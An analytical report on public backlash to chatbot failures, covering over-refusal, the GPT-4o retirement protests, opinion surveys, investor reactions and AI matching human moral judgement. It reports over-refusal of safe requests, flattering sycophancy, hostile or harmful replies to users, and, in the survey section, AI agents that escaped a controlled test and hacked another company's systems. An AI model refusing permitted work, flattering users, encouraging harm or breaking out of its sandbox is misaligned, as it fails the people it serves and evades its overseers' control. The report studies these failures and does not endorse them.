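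These percentages don't apply to ordinary use, because the tests contain only suspicious-looking requests. If 1% of a million daily requests were of this kind, an over-refusal rate of 11% would mean about 1,100 wrongful refusals a day. Most of those users would rephrase the question without complaining, so developers can easily underestimate the problem.

### Training for a safe answer

Refusal training teaches a model to sort requests into permitted and forbidden ones, which works badly when part of the answer would be safe. A developer can instead reward the model for giving the most helpful reply that does no harm. ChatGPT gave such a reply to the tester who posed as a girl with an eating disorder, and a flat refusal would have been less useful and no safer.

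*Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) uses a five-point scale that reflects this difference. A direct answer scores 1, a partial refusal that may offer a safe alternative scores 2, and a reply that scolds the user or refuses even safe related requests scores 5.

The paper also describes how to train a model to refuse less. On harmless prompts, one program scores how helpful a reply is, a second checks whether it is a refusal, and the model's reward is the average of the two scores. If both scores ran from 0 to 1, a good answer might get (0.8 + 1)/2 = 0.9 and a polite refusal (0.2 + 0)/2 = 0.1. On harmful prompts, the rewards have to favor refusals, or the model would learn to answer everything.

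Answers are harder to grade for safety than refusals are. Al Hasan and Biswas used two AI judges, which agreed closely on how often models over-refused but differed substantially on harmful compliance. A developer that replaces refusals with partial answers may therefore find it harder to tell whether the model has become less safe.

### The protests over GPT-4o

Removing a criticised model could cause a backlash too. In August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. Users began protesting within hours, and the company reversed the decision within a day, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*.

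In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) examined 1,482 English posts on X about the removal of GPT-4o. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13% described relying on it for work. One user called its sudden loss "a huge blow to business". Posts complaining about losing the choice of model were more likely to use the language of rights, though this is only an association.

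On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that newer versions had better personalities and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That could be hundreds of thousands of people, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by To Vima. More than 20,000 people signed petitions. Brandon Estrella, a marketer who said the model had talked him out of a suicide attempt, called its removal "evil".

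In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts in the campaign between August 2025 and March 2026. The accounts averaged about ten posts each, so the posts are a poor guide to what most users wanted. The most common theme, in 15.3% of the posts clear enough to classify, was how OpenAI had handled the dispute and whether users could trust it. Only 2.3% were mainly about finding an alternative.

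The protesters' losses may still have been real, but neither their accounts nor the lawsuits can show what would have happened without GPT-4o. The Human Line Project, a support group, says most of the 300 cases of chatbot-related delusion it has collected involved GPT-4o. But the model was ChatGPT's default for 451 days, so it would probably appear in many of them even if it were no more dangerous than other models.

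The same warmth may have helped some users and harmed others. If so, OpenAI could not remove the harm without disappointing somebody. It could have disappointed fewer people by giving notice the first time. People still protested in 2026, when OpenAI gave about two weeks' notice and let users adjust the warmth of newer models.

### What makes an apology credible?

An apology is easier to believe if the developer states what caused the failure, publishes what it changed and gives outsiders a way to check that the change worked.

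Developers' public explanations can be incomplete, and OpenAI's announcement in January may be an example. The Journal's sources said that officials gave another reason in internal meetings: the company found it hard to contain GPT-4o's potential for harm. If they are right, the announcement did not fully explain the point that mattered most to the families suing OpenAI.

A fix can help and still be too narrow. After OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic update of April 2025, ChatGPT went back to a March version that, according to the Journal, was still sycophantic. xAI published Grok's new system prompt, but outsiders could learn nothing about the underlying model from it. Delphi's researchers did better than either company by publishing error rates on the same test before and after retraining.

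Checking a fix takes few tests if the failure was common on some kind of prompt. If Google had cut Gemini's error rate on historical portraits from 10% to 1%, a tester with 300 such prompts would expect errors to fall from 30 to 3. The tester would need to write new prompts, since a developer can fix the famous examples without fixing similar ones. For very rare failures, outsiders have to rely on the developer's word or on an auditor with access to the developer's records.

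### Do firms fix what is visible first?

Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that problems like Sydney's would be "impossible to discover in the lab". But months earlier, a previous version of Sydney had told a user in India named Gupta, "You are alone and powerless", according to another Fortune (2023) report. Microsoft may never have seen that exchange, since a single complaint is easy to miss, but it limited conversations only after the problem had become widely known.

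OpenAI's treatment of GPT-4o also fits this pattern. OpenAI withdrew the April update within days, while people were sharing examples of its absurd flattery, but left the older version available for most of the next nine months. In August, the loudest public demand was to keep the model. The Tech Justice Law Project, which represents many of the plaintiffs, claims that OpenAI introduced basic safety measures only after the group's clients had spoken out and sued. The group has an interest in saying so, but lawsuits do make private harm public, which gives a company that fears scandal a reason to act.

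Visible failures may also get fixed sooner because they are easier to fix. Google could turn off pictures of people in a day, but developers have no similarly simple way to make a chatbot less flattering without changing the rest of its manner. This explanation works less well for Grok's sexualised images, because xAI eventually blocked them in the app too and could presumably have done so when X restricted Grok's public account. Stopping the public posts first was defensible, since posting a picture under the victim's own photograph does extra harm, but that doesn't explain why xAI didn't block the private images at the same time.

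## Did the backlash reduce use or trust?

Few people seem to have stopped using chatbots for long because of a scandal. Americans did become more pessimistic about AI over the same period, but it is hard to say how much the scandals contributed, because pollsters usually ask about AI in general and many people are also worried about their jobs.

### Use after the scandals

Grok became more popular during the scandal over its sexualised images. In January 2026, while several governments were investigating the images, its share of daily chatbot-app users rose to 15.2%, from 12% in December, according to Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026). Reuters' *Musk's AI chatbot Grok gains US market share amid sexualized images backlash* (2026) used the same firm's data and put Grok's US share at 17.8%, up from 14%. Molla reported in *Grok has been climbing Apple and Google's app store rankings* that the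 app also rose in both stores' rankings while critics were calling for its removal.

Downloads of the Grok app then fell by nearly 60%, from more than 20 million in January to about 8.3 million in April. Social Media Today, citing a Wall Street Journal report, linked the fall to X's decision to reserve some functions for paying users. A boycott would probably have been strongest in January, when the story was in the news every day, so the timing suggests that the fall came more from losing people who wanted the image tool than from losing people it had offended. Downloads also count only new installations, so they can fall while the number of users rises.

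X lost 11 million monthly users in the EU, almost 15%, in the second half of 2025. Nearly all of that loss came before the Grok image scandal, though Grok's antisemitic posts in July might have contributed.

The backlash probably did no lasting damage to Gemini. Its share of the app market rose from 14.7% in January 2025 to 25.2% a year later, and its website passed 2 billion monthly visits for the first time in January 2026, according to Fortune (2026). These figures are too late to show whether there was a dip in the weeks after Google paused Gemini's images of people.

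ChatGPT grew from 500 million weekly users in March 2025 to 1.2 billion in September 2026, by OpenAI's count. That period included the flattery episode, the protests over GPT-4o and most of the lawsuits over suicides. Apptopia reported that ChatGPT's share of the app market fell from 69.1% to 45.3% in the year to January 2026, while the whole market grew by 152%. If both figures refer to daily users, its daily users still grew by about 65% (2.52 × 45.3 ÷ 69.1 = 1.65). Traffic to ChatGPT's website fell for two months at the end of 2025 and recovered in January. Gemini's traffic rose by 28% in December, so some people may simply have preferred a rival product.

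Character.AI had 20 million monthly users while it faced several lawsuits, according to The Decoder's *Character.ai keeps young people glued to their smartphones*, and its chief executive put average use at 80 minutes a day. But the backlash reduced use among children, mainly because the company changed the product. Dataconomy's *Character AI is closing the door on under 18 users* (2025) reported a noticeable decline in under-18 use even before the company ended open-ended chat for minors.

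### Why growth is weak evidence of acceptance

Rapid growth can make a large loss of users hard to see. Suppose bad publicity put off 5% of the people who would otherwise have been using ChatGPT by September 2026. Without that publicity, OpenAI would have had 1.26 billion weekly users instead of 1.2 billion. About 63 million people would have stayed away, but the company could still have reported that its audience had more than doubled.

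Some of the strongest objectors may never have started using chatbots. In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), 49% of US adults said they used chatbots, up from 33% in 2024, when the question was worded slightly differently. Pew asked non-users about five possible reasons: lack of interest, privacy, inaccuracy, not knowing how, and fear of judgement. Six in ten called lack of interest a major reason. None of the five covers offensive or dangerous replies, so the question could not have detected a boycott on moral grounds.

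Other people may use a system without knowing about its failures. In the same survey, 44% of adults had heard a lot about chatbots, but we can't tell from that whether they had heard about Grok's images or Adam Raine.

A lack of alternatives explains continued use of Google's AI summaries better than continued use of ChatGPT. ChatGPT users can switch to Gemini or Claude in a minute, but Google puts its summaries above ordinary search results. Pew Research Center found that 60% of adults read such summaries, and another 10% weren't sure whether they did. People who read a summary because it is at the top of the page have not necessarily forgiven Google for the one that recommended putting glue on pizza.

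People can also accept a risk for themselves and reject it for children. Most users probably never have the kind of conversation that led to the lawsuits, since 42% of adults use chatbots to search for information but only 10% use them for emotional support and 4% for companionship. Many also find chatbots useful: 30% think using them helps their productivity, and 5% think it hurts. An adult can use ChatGPT for spreadsheets and believe, without contradiction, that lonely 13-year-olds shouldn't have it, but someone looking only at usage figures would assume that adult was satisfied with the product.

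### What the surveys asked, and when

Surveys since mid-July 2026 may also reflect hacking by AI agents, so any rise in distrust after that could be a reaction to the agents instead of anything a chatbot wrote. That summer, OpenAI disclosed that its agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, had escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company's systems. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, which carries a September Reuters/Ipsos poll, cites the break-in as an example of AI's cybersecurity risks.

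Both of Pew Research Center's 2026 surveys, including the one behind *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), and a Quinnipiac University poll (2026) came before the break-ins. Gallup published *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) in late July, but it probably finished the interviews before the news too, since it had done the previous year's in May.

| Survey | Date and sample | Answer measured | Earlier result | 2026 result |
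|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | 17–23 February; 5,119 adults | Little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 59% (2024) | 59% |
| Quinnipiac University | Released 30 March | AI will do more harm than good in day-to-day life | 44% (April 2025) | 55% |
| Pew Research Center | 22–28 June; 3,488 adults | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 50% (June 2025) | 52% |
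| Gallup | Released in July | Trust businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly | 31% (May 2025) | 27% |
| Gallup | Released in July | AI does more harm than good | 31% (2025) | 39% |
| Reuters/Ipsos (The Straits Times) | Ended 20 September; 1,277 adults | AI is having a negative impact on society | 36% (August) | 39% |

Scandals alone don't easily explain Gallup's trust figures. Trust rose from 21% in 2023 to 31% in 2025 (Gallup, 2025), although the Gemini scandal happened between those surveys. The 2025 interviews, with 3,007 adults, began about a week after OpenAI started withdrawing an update that made ChatGPT flatter users. Trust then fell four points over the next year, which included Grok's worst outputs and the first lawsuits against OpenAI over suicides. If the 2026 sample was about as large, the sampling error on the difference would be between two and three points, so the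 fall is probably real but small.

Bentley University quotes the question as "How much do you trust businesses to use artificial intelligence responsibly?", so respondents may have been thinking of their bank or employer. CNN asked more directly about AI developers in a June 2026 poll. In that poll, 69% of Americans trusted them "a little" or "not at all" to do what is best for users, according to Good Morning America, but one poll can't show a trend.

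The longest survey series on public concern about AI changed most before most of these episodes happened. According to Pew Research Center (2026), the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023, and it has stayed between 50% and 52% since. Sydney's conversation with Kevin Roose took place during that rise, but so did ChatGPT's first months of mass use, which gave people many other reasons to worry about AI. The national figure barely changed after the later scandals, though they may have kept concern from falling as people got used to chatbots.

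Adults under 30 are an exception. Their concern rose from 39% in 2024 to 55% in 2026, and they are also among the heaviest users of chatbots. They might be reacting to stories about people their own age, but they have also become more worried about work. The share who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 61% to 73% over the same two years. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), people who expected AI to take jobs were also more pessimistic about it in other ways.

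The trend also differs by party. The share of Pew respondents who lacked confidence in companies was 59% in both 2024 and 2026, but it fell from 60% to 53% among Republicans and rose from 59% to 65% among Democrats. Lack of confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI also fell among Republicans and rose among Democrats, by larger amounts. The change of president is a more likely cause of this pattern than any chatbot's reply.

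The effect of the break-ins is also hard to see. Reuters/Ipsos conducted both of its polls in the table after the news, and the three-point rise between them could be chance. One poll has a margin of error of three points, so the difference between two polls of similar size has a margin of about four. In October, 64% of Americans told AP-NORC that AI was developing "too fast", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). In February, 63% of Pew's respondents said "too quickly", but another 16% weren't sure. Among those who gave an opinion, the figure was 75%. So the AP-NORC and Pew polls don't establish that the break-ins made people more worried about the pace of AI.

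People can become more worried about AI while using it more. In December 2025, Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reported that 48% of registered voters used AI at least monthly, up six points since June, and that 63% were extremely or very worried about it, up seven points in two years.

### Did investors punish the companies?

Economists estimate the effect of news on a company's value with an *event study*. They first use past prices to estimate how a share normally moves with the market, then compare its actual return with the return that relationship predicts:

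Abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Here α is the share's usual return when the market is flat, and β measures how strongly the share responds to the market. If α is zero and β is 1.2, a 1% fall in the market predicts a 1.2% fall in the share. If the share falls by 3%, its abnormal return is −1.8%. Adding up the abnormal returns over the days around the event gives the *cumulative abnormal return*. Averaging over many events reduces the influence of other news, but that isn't possible with a single case like Alphabet's fall after the Gemini scandal.

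*How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (2024) reports an average cumulative abnormal return of −21.04% after AI incidents, and a three-day loss of 0.13% across the financial industry. The first figure comes from only five US firms, so one large loss could account for most of it. For example, if four of the firms had lost 5% each, the fifth would have lost 85%. A bank's AI failure may also involve money or customer data, so it is a poor guide to how much an offensive reply would cost a company.

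Research on cyberattacks gives another reason for caution. *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents*, by Marechal, Celeny and colleagues, found no statistically significant effect across the market for incidents from 2012 to 2022 after correcting for two problems. Share prices often become more volatile around an event, which makes large movements more likely by chance. Abnormal returns on different shares can also be correlated, so 100 events may provide much less evidence than 100 independent ones.

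Ignoring correlation between the events' abnormal returns can make a loss look much more significant than it is. With n events and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of the average abnormal return is 1 + (n − 1)ρ times what it would be if the returns were independent. For 100 events and a correlation of 0.1, the variance is 10.9 times as large, and the standard error about 3.3 times as large. A loss that seemed to be four standard errors from zero would be only 1.2 standard errors away, and could easily be chance.

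Event studies can't measure how investors reacted to several of the best-known scandals. OpenAI, xAI and Character.AI had no publicly traded shares when their chatbots caused outrage, so there was no daily share price to study.

### Where the backlash lasted

The backlash had its most lasting effects on particular products. A company can permanently withdraw a chatbot while people keep using chatbots in general. Microsoft never brought Tay back, Meta never reopened its Galactica demo, and Character.AI stopped letting children have open-ended conversations.

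The backlash affected companies less. Google and OpenAI kept growing. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and partly blamed legal and regulatory pressure in its Chapter 11 notice, but it also had revenue problems, as Dupré reported. Only 0.174% of Americans paid for Grok in the second quarter of 2026, according to a survey of 260,000 people reported in Republic World's *Musk's Grok Chatbot Falls Behind as ChatGPT, Claude, and Gemini Surge Ahead* (2026). But without a figure from before the image scandal, this doesn't show that Grok lost customers because of the scandal.

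Governments responded to some of the anger with rules that will outlast the news coverage, including the EU's ban on sexual deepfakes and the US order on "woke AI". They also used existing powers. French authorities searched X's Paris offices on 3 February 2026 as part of an investigation into how the company handled illegal content. Lawfare described this as a move from voluntary dialogue to criminal enforcement.

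It is less clear that the episodes created a general norm of caution. Eight in ten voters already favoured a careful approach in the Fox News poll of December 2025, before the image scandal and the agent break-ins. That preference may also be shallow, since most Americans in the CBS News poll wanted AI development to slow down, but most also thought the US had to develop it faster than China.

Companies, legislators and parents' groups now largely accept that children need separate rules, although they disagree about what the rules should be. This is the best candidate for a new norm, but it may be too narrow. A critic quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* objected that an age limit leaves Character.AI's incentives unchanged and that some adults are susceptible to the same manipulation.

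## Would the public accept an AI that matches typical human moral judgement but sometimes errs?

People kept using chatbots through repeated scandals, so they may already tolerate some moral failures. A developer could ask for that tolerance openly by training a system to give the verdict most people in a stated population would give, and admitting that it will occasionally give one most of them reject. The public would put up with these exceptions, as people do with friends and colleagues.

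Current models come close to matching typical human moral judgement on questions where people largely agree. It is harder to believe that the public would accept their occasional errors. We forgive one another's odd opinions, but hardly anyone would forgive a friend who approved of genocide, and errors like that cause the backlash.

### Who has defended the idea?

In *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment*, Schuster and Kilov (2025) review the closest proposals, which involve training AI on moral judgements from many ordinary people. Delphi is one example. Another is the Moral Machine, a website by Edmond Awad and others that asked people around the world whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. Its creators saw it as a way for a community to decide what it believes is right. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Joshua Skorburg, who also favour learning from people's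 judgements, denied wanting an AI to tell people what is "really and truly moral". These proponents mostly offer typical judgement as a fair basis for shared decisions and don't claim that it is always correct.

*But exactly how complex and fragile*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, offers an argument for tolerating the errors. It points out that the world is already full of people whose values differ a little from those of humanity at large. On this view, the test is whether we can correct an AI's faults faster than its influence grows. The post is about AI that might one day make most decisions, but the same test suits chatbots.

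A system trained on a crowd's judgements might even judge better than the crowd's typical member. The Condorcet jury theorem gives this some support. If 101 people judge independently and each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. But if each has a 40% chance, the majority will be right only about 2% of the time.

Schuster and Kilov argue that on controversial moral questions we can't tell whether typical human judgement is right, because nobody can check the answers independently. For example, if most people wrongly think a car should protect the young at the expense of the old, more training data will only teach the model their mistake more reliably.

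Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, doubt that human preferences are the right target for AI alignment, since some humans are sadists. A majority standard would exclude sadists' preferences because sadists are a minority, but it wouldn't exclude a cruelty that most people approve of.

### How closely do models match people?

In *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026), Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues gave several models 500 short moral questions in English and compared the answers with the majority view of three human annotators. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 each matched the majority on 88–89% of the questions. Any two annotators agreed 88% of the time.

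Comparing these figures directly favours the models, because agreeing with a majority is easier than agreeing with an individual. If two annotators agree 88% of the time, a typical annotator matches the majority of three about 94% of the time, although that majority includes the annotator's own vote. The annotators also came from a pool of only five people.

Models match human moral judgement much less closely when people disagree. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) used 1,618 dilemmas from a Reddit advice forum, with an average of 32 human verdicts on each, and asked each of ten models for as many verdicts as people had given. It then compared the share of people who called the behaviour acceptable with the share of a model's answers that did. The average gap was 25 percentage points for the best models. It was smallest where at least 90% of people agreed,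 and about 34 points where people split almost evenly. If half of people find something acceptable, a gap of 34 points could mean that the model calls it acceptable 84% of the time.

Those models are now old, but newer ones still disagree on contested questions. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, gave the same verdict on 79 of 100 scenarios. The other 21 were mostly scenarios philosophers argue about, such as whether to torture someone to find a bomb. The test did not compare the models with people, but when two models give different verdicts, at least one must differ from the majority opinion among people.

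Models also tend to turn people's leanings into near-certainties, according to the review *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). In *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, researchers gave chatbots the Moral Machine's dilemmas and scored each preference from 0 (none) to 1 (absolute). Models in the GPT-4o family mostly scored about 0.8 for sparing people who obeyed the law, while humans scored 0.4. Such a model gives the majority's verdict and would count as accurate, but users couldn't tell from its answers how many people disagree.

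The evidence from other countries is less encouraging. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) found that models' moral judgements changed with the language of the question, only partly in line with local opinion. In *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (2025), GPT-4o was among the models that matched international surveys more closely, while some other models' answers correlated negatively with them. *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (2025) found that models understated differences between countries and treated most topics as more acceptable than people did. That study included models as old as GPT-2, so current systems may do better.

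An AI can also reach the same verdicts as people for different reasons. In a study by Machidon and colleagues, human annotators and models that judged an action wrong chose from ten principles, such as harm and honesty, to explain why. Of the principles that either of two annotators chose, both chose 42% on average. The overlap was 35% between a model and an annotator, and 69% between two leading models. The models' reasons resembled one another's much more than they resembled people's. A system that reaches the right verdict for unusual reasons may go wrong when the case changes slightly, as Delphi did when someone added that a genocide would create jobs.

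*Discerning What Matters* (2025) compares moral prediction with arithmetic. A program that perfectly predicted people's answers to maths questions would copy their mistakes, such as the belief that multiplying always makes a number bigger. Models can also make mistakes of their own. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* describes models that were biased towards answering either "yes" or "no", a bias that people did not share. This is a problem for the proposal to match typical human judgement, which depends on the public treating an AI's errors like the familiar lapses of other people.

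### Do people like the advice?

Judging a model on its verdicts alone is a hard test because the model can't give its reasons. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) tested full written advice instead. GPT-4 replied to 20 dilemmas from The Ethicist, a New York Times column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, in Appiah's style. In a pilot study, 187 people, including academics and clergy, read the replies without knowing who had written which. They rated GPT-4's and Appiah's advice about equally useful, and when they had to choose, they preferred GPT-4's 57% of the time.

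The main experiment had 642 participants. One group, before seeing any advice, preferred to consult a human expert 72.6% of the time. A second group read Appiah's reply and the AI's, with each labelled by author, and chose Appiah's 53.2% of the time. A third group read them without labels and chose his 46.3% of the time. Part of the drop from 72.6% to 53.2% may come from a change of question, since the researchers asked the first group whom they would rather consult and the second group which advice was more useful. The effect of the labels, about seven points, is a cleaner measure of prejudice against AI.

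*A moral Turing test* (Garcia, Qian and Palminteri, 2026) also found that people agreed less with moral judgements they believed came from an AI, whether a person or an AI had written them. This could be prejudice, but people may also guess that a judgement they dislike came from a machine. The study used models from the GPT-3.5 family, whose weaknesses may have made such guesses easier.

In other studies, people rated AI even more highly. Dillion and others found that people rated GPT-4o's advice above the Ethicist's. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024), 299 US adults who didn't know the source rated GPT-4's moral evaluations above those of university students. A response to that study, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the result to GPT-4's style. Style is less likely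 to explain Meincke and colleagues' result, because they had GPT-4 imitate Appiah's style.

These studies make it plausible that people would accept moral advice from an AI that is working normally. But participants compared two competent replies, so the results are little evidence of whether people would forgive a serious failure. Someone who prefers GPT-4's advice to Appiah's may still stop trusting GPT-4 after one reply that encourages a lonely teenager to die.

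People may also trust AI partly for the wrong reason, since they infer its morality from its intelligence. Myers and Everett accept that more capable models currently tend to fit human moral intuitions better, but attribute this largely to developers' deliberate safety work. If a company cut back on that work, people might still trust its models because they seemed intelligent.

### What happens when people disagree?

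On a moral question that splits people 70 to 30, an AI that always gives the majority's answer to a million typical users will displease about 300,000 of them, even though it has made no errors by the standard of typical human moral judgement.

Human advisers would displease even more people than the system. Two people picked at random would disagree about this question 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3), so a million conversations with random advisers would leave about 420,000 askers unhappy. But people in the minority will find that three advisers in ten agree with them, while the system never will. It would displease the same people every time, which is harder to accept than an occasional disagreement with a friend.

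Schuster and Kilov argue that these dissenters have no good reason to accept the verdict, because they can't check that it is probably right and it doesn't come from a fair political procedure. In a referendum on whether a history of substance abuse should affect a patient's place on a transplant waiting list, people could debate the policy first, and the losers would know how the votes had decided it. Crowdworkers who label examples never debate a policy, and they can't know how their answers will affect the model.

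This argument is strong against a system that allocates organs, because patients can't opt out of the waiting list, but much weaker against a chatbot that advises someone whether to forgive a friend, because the user can ignore the advice. Users who don't have to share a system could also choose the values behind its advice. A forum post, *AI alignment with humans… but with which humans?*, gives the example of a household robot that serves people with conflicting interests: two parents, a teenager, a toddler and a grandparent with Alzheimer's disease. Somebody in that house will often be unhappy with the robot, however well it predicts what most people think.

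### Does it matter that everyone gets the same error?

If a million people ask the same question of a million independent human advisers, each with a 1% chance of giving bad advice, then almost certainly close to 10,000 people will get bad advice. If they all consult one model that has the same 1% chance of being wrong and always gives the same answer, the expected number is still 10,000, but there is a 99% chance that nobody gets bad advice and a 1% chance that all million people do.

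Second opinions also lose much of their value. Two independent advisers would both be wrong in only one in 10,000 cases, but asking the same model twice would be no safer than asking it once. Switching to another company's model may help less than people expect. In Machidon and colleagues' study, the leading models agreed with one another on 91% of the questions, slightly more often than the annotators did. Real models are less uniform than the one in this example, because their answers vary with the wording of the question and from one attempt to the next.

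Schuster and Kilov describe a similar problem with self-driving cars. Some human drivers put their own safety ahead of pedestrians', but which pedestrians suffer is largely a matter of chance. If every self-driving car did the same, the transport system itself would put pedestrians at a disadvantage.

The best reply is that a developer can correct a shared error for everyone at once, which is impossible with a million prejudiced human advisers. Within days, OpenAI withdrew the update that made GPT-4o flatter its users, but only after users had complained. A subtler error could last for years if most users agreed with it.

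### Who answers for the verdict?

People accept lapses from each other partly because they can demand an explanation and hold repeat offences against the offender. Talat and colleagues argue that a system without agency can't bear responsibility. They see ethics as something people work out through debate, which a machine's verdict can cut short.

A developer can take responsibility for its model, much as an employer does for its staff. This addresses much of the objection if the developer compensates people and lets them challenge bad answers. But the developer can't fully explain an answer, because it doesn't fully understand the model and the model's own explanation may be unreliable.

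### Why is counting errors not enough?

A system with a low overall failure rate can still fail often in particular cases, which is especially unfair if those cases fall on one group of users. If it fails 5% of the time for 1% of users and 0.05% of the time for everyone else, the overall rate is only about 0.1%, but someone in the 1% is 100 times as likely to get a bad answer. Humans also treat some groups worse than others, but unequal treatment is easier to measure in a machine, as Delphi's researchers did with their human-rights test.

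The total also ignores how bad each error is. The expected harm is the number of errors of each kind multiplied by the harm that each one does, added up over all kinds. In this invented example, a minor error does 1 unit of harm and a grave one does 10,000:

| Per million answers | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Minor errors | 990 | 4,999 |
| Grave errors | 10 | 1 |
| All errors | 1,000 | 5,000 |
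| Expected harm | 100,990 | 14,999 |

System A errs a fifth as often as system B but causes nearly seven times as much harm. People would disagree about how much worse a grave error is than a minor one, but they don't need a precise figure to rank the systems. A does more harm whenever a grave error is more than about 445 times as bad as a minor one. Few people would put the ratio lower than that if the minor error is a silly verdict about mashed potatoes and the grave one helps a child to die.

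The weights should reflect harm and not outrage, or the developer may simply fix the most visible errors first.

### Which remedies might raise acceptance?

Models match people worst on contested questions, so a system could abstain on them. But people need the most help with those questions, whereas most already know, as Russo and colleagues point out, that it is wrong to steal candy from a toddler.

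Presenting several views would keep the system useful. Russo and colleagues prompted models with values that people had expressed about similar topics, and the models' judgements became 64% better aligned with human ones, though the researchers did not ask whether users liked the result. Presenting several views can also be worse than presenting one. When Gemini called the wrongness of paedophilia "multifaceted", it angered people by treating a settled question as open. Developers should therefore check how divided people are on a question before having a model present both sides.

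Fixed prohibitions, like the top-down principles that Jiang and colleagues recommended, most directly address the errors the public is least likely to forgive. In the example above, a prohibition that prevented nine of system A's ten grave errors would cut its expected harm from 100,990 to 10,990. Even if it also caused 4,000 needless refusals, each as bad as a minor error, the total would be only 14,990.

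Publishing an AI's behaviour rules would let people object before anything went wrong, and public input would give them some say in the rules. If people could debate the rules and see how their votes counted, the process would be closer to the transplant referendum than crowdsourced labelling is. Schuster and Kilov doubt that *constitutional AI*, which trains a model on written principles, would give dissenters good reason to accept its verdicts. But one of their tests is very strict, since a procedure fails if even one affected person has no good reason to accept it.

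Independent audits could reveal failures that an average error rate hides, if the auditors reported separate rates for each group and level of severity. But even accurate figures might not reassure anyone, since a widely used system with a very low error rate can still make grave errors every day.

The case that these remedies would reduce harm is stronger than the case that they would make people more forgiving. Bigman and Gray found that people object less when a machine only advises a human, which is some reason for an AI to offer several views rather than a single verdict. In Meincke and colleagues' experiment, people liked GPT-4's advice less when they knew where it came from, so openness could make people less accepting. That experiment did not test abstention, prohibitions, published rules, public input or audits.

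A more direct test would show all participants the same terrible reply from a chatbot and tell randomly chosen groups different things about its developer. One group might read that the developer had published its rules, another that it had consulted the public, and another that it had passed an independent audit. Researchers could then ask each group whether the chatbot should stay online.
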